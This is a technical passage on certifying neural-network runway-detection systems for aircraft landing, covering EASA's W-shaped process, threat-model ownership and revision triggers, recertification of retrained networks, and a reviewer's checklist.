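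EASA organizes its guidance around a W-shaped process, which is the part most relevant to changes to a trained model. The process starts with requirements, followed by data, training, verification of the trained model, and a second verification on the aircraft's computer. Finally, an independent check confirms that nobody used the test data for training. A retrained network would logically return to the data or training step and repeat everything after it.

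Paul and colleagues report that the FAA and NASA are considering a different basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. Under this approach, called "Overarching Properties", an applicant argues that the intended behaviour is right, the system implements it, and anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. Paul and colleagues still start their example with an ordinary hazard analysis under ARP 4761, which considers both loss and malfunction of every function. They rate both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic because the aircraft can no longer land safely in either case.

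The joint group SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 was founded to prepare standards for AI in aviation. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) described its work as still in progress. A statement of concerns does not tell an applicant how to comply, and drafts can change before adoption. Applicants should therefore agree with the authority in writing which issue of each document applies to their project.

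### A procedure for revising the threat model

One named person at the manufacturer should own the threat model, and should not report to the team that trains the network. The owner needs the authority to restrict the system's use at an airport or in certain weather during an investigation. Airlines supply recordings and crew reports, but the owner decides whether an event fits an existing entry in the threat model.

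For each event, the archive should hold:

- the original images, with the detected corners, stated uncertainties, residuals and monitor outputs;
- the independent position, with the time, weather and runway in use;
- the versions of the network, the runway database and the camera calibration.

The dataset should also contain a random sample of uneventful approaches. Durand and colleagues recommend putting images and labels under version control and recording every change as a formal engineering change. They also recommend keeping each trained model's training settings, software versions and random starting values so that engineers can reproduce it.

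The owner should review the threat model at least once a year, as ICAO recommends for the ionospheric one, and immediately after any of these triggers:

- an error exceeds the protection level, with or without an alert;
- an event fits no entry, or exceeds the bound or rate of one;
- a monitor's rejection rate changes markedly at one airport or in one season;
- an airport changes its markings, lights or runway layout;
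- the manufacturer changes the network, camera, mounting or onboard computer, or extends the permitted domain.

After a serious event, the owner first restricts use of the system, then adds or changes the threat model entry and recalculates the integrity risk. Engineers should search the archive for earlier cases that nobody recognized. A new fault mode found only once still matters because it raises the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of encountering an unseen mode.

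A retrained network should count as a new system until it has passed the same checks as the old one. Engineers repeat the simulation search and every injection, then run the network on the whole archive. They should compare individual approaches as well as totals. Suppose the old network failed on 160 archived approaches and the new one fails on 100, including 30 that the old one handled correctly. The total has improved, but those 30 failures may include a new fault mode.

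Results also need to be separated by condition. In Paul and colleagues' example, a network trained on all kinds of light had a combined squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in three daytime conditions.

After retraining the network, engineers must also rebuild the behaviour monitor's internal ranges, because they are specific to each network. An input monitor needs new limits whenever the training images change.

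Durand and colleagues propose a separate certification set that developers never see. If developers learn which of its images a network failed on and train on similar ones, the set is no longer an independent test, and the quality team has to replace the affected part. Durand and colleagues also exclude networks that keep learning in operation, since nobody would have verified the version in use.

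### A reviewer's list

A reviewer can judge a submitted threat model by these questions:

1. Does every condition fall inside the nominal domain, under a listed fault mode or in the unmonitored risk?
2. Does each entry state how the corners move, which of them move together and how long the effect lasts?
3. What evidence supports each bound, and did engineers test beyond it?
4. Does each fault rate come from records of this network under the conditions of use?
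5. Does the list cover faults that leave no misfit, including the wrong runway and an outdated database?
6. Which check detects each fault, and does that check still work when satellite navigation has failed?
7. Do the test results separate lost outputs from wrong ones, and one condition from another?
8. Which faults did the search, the injections and the flights reveal that were not on the first list?
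9. Who owns the threat model, and what events oblige that person to change it?
10. Which version of the network does the evidence describe, and is it the version that will fly?
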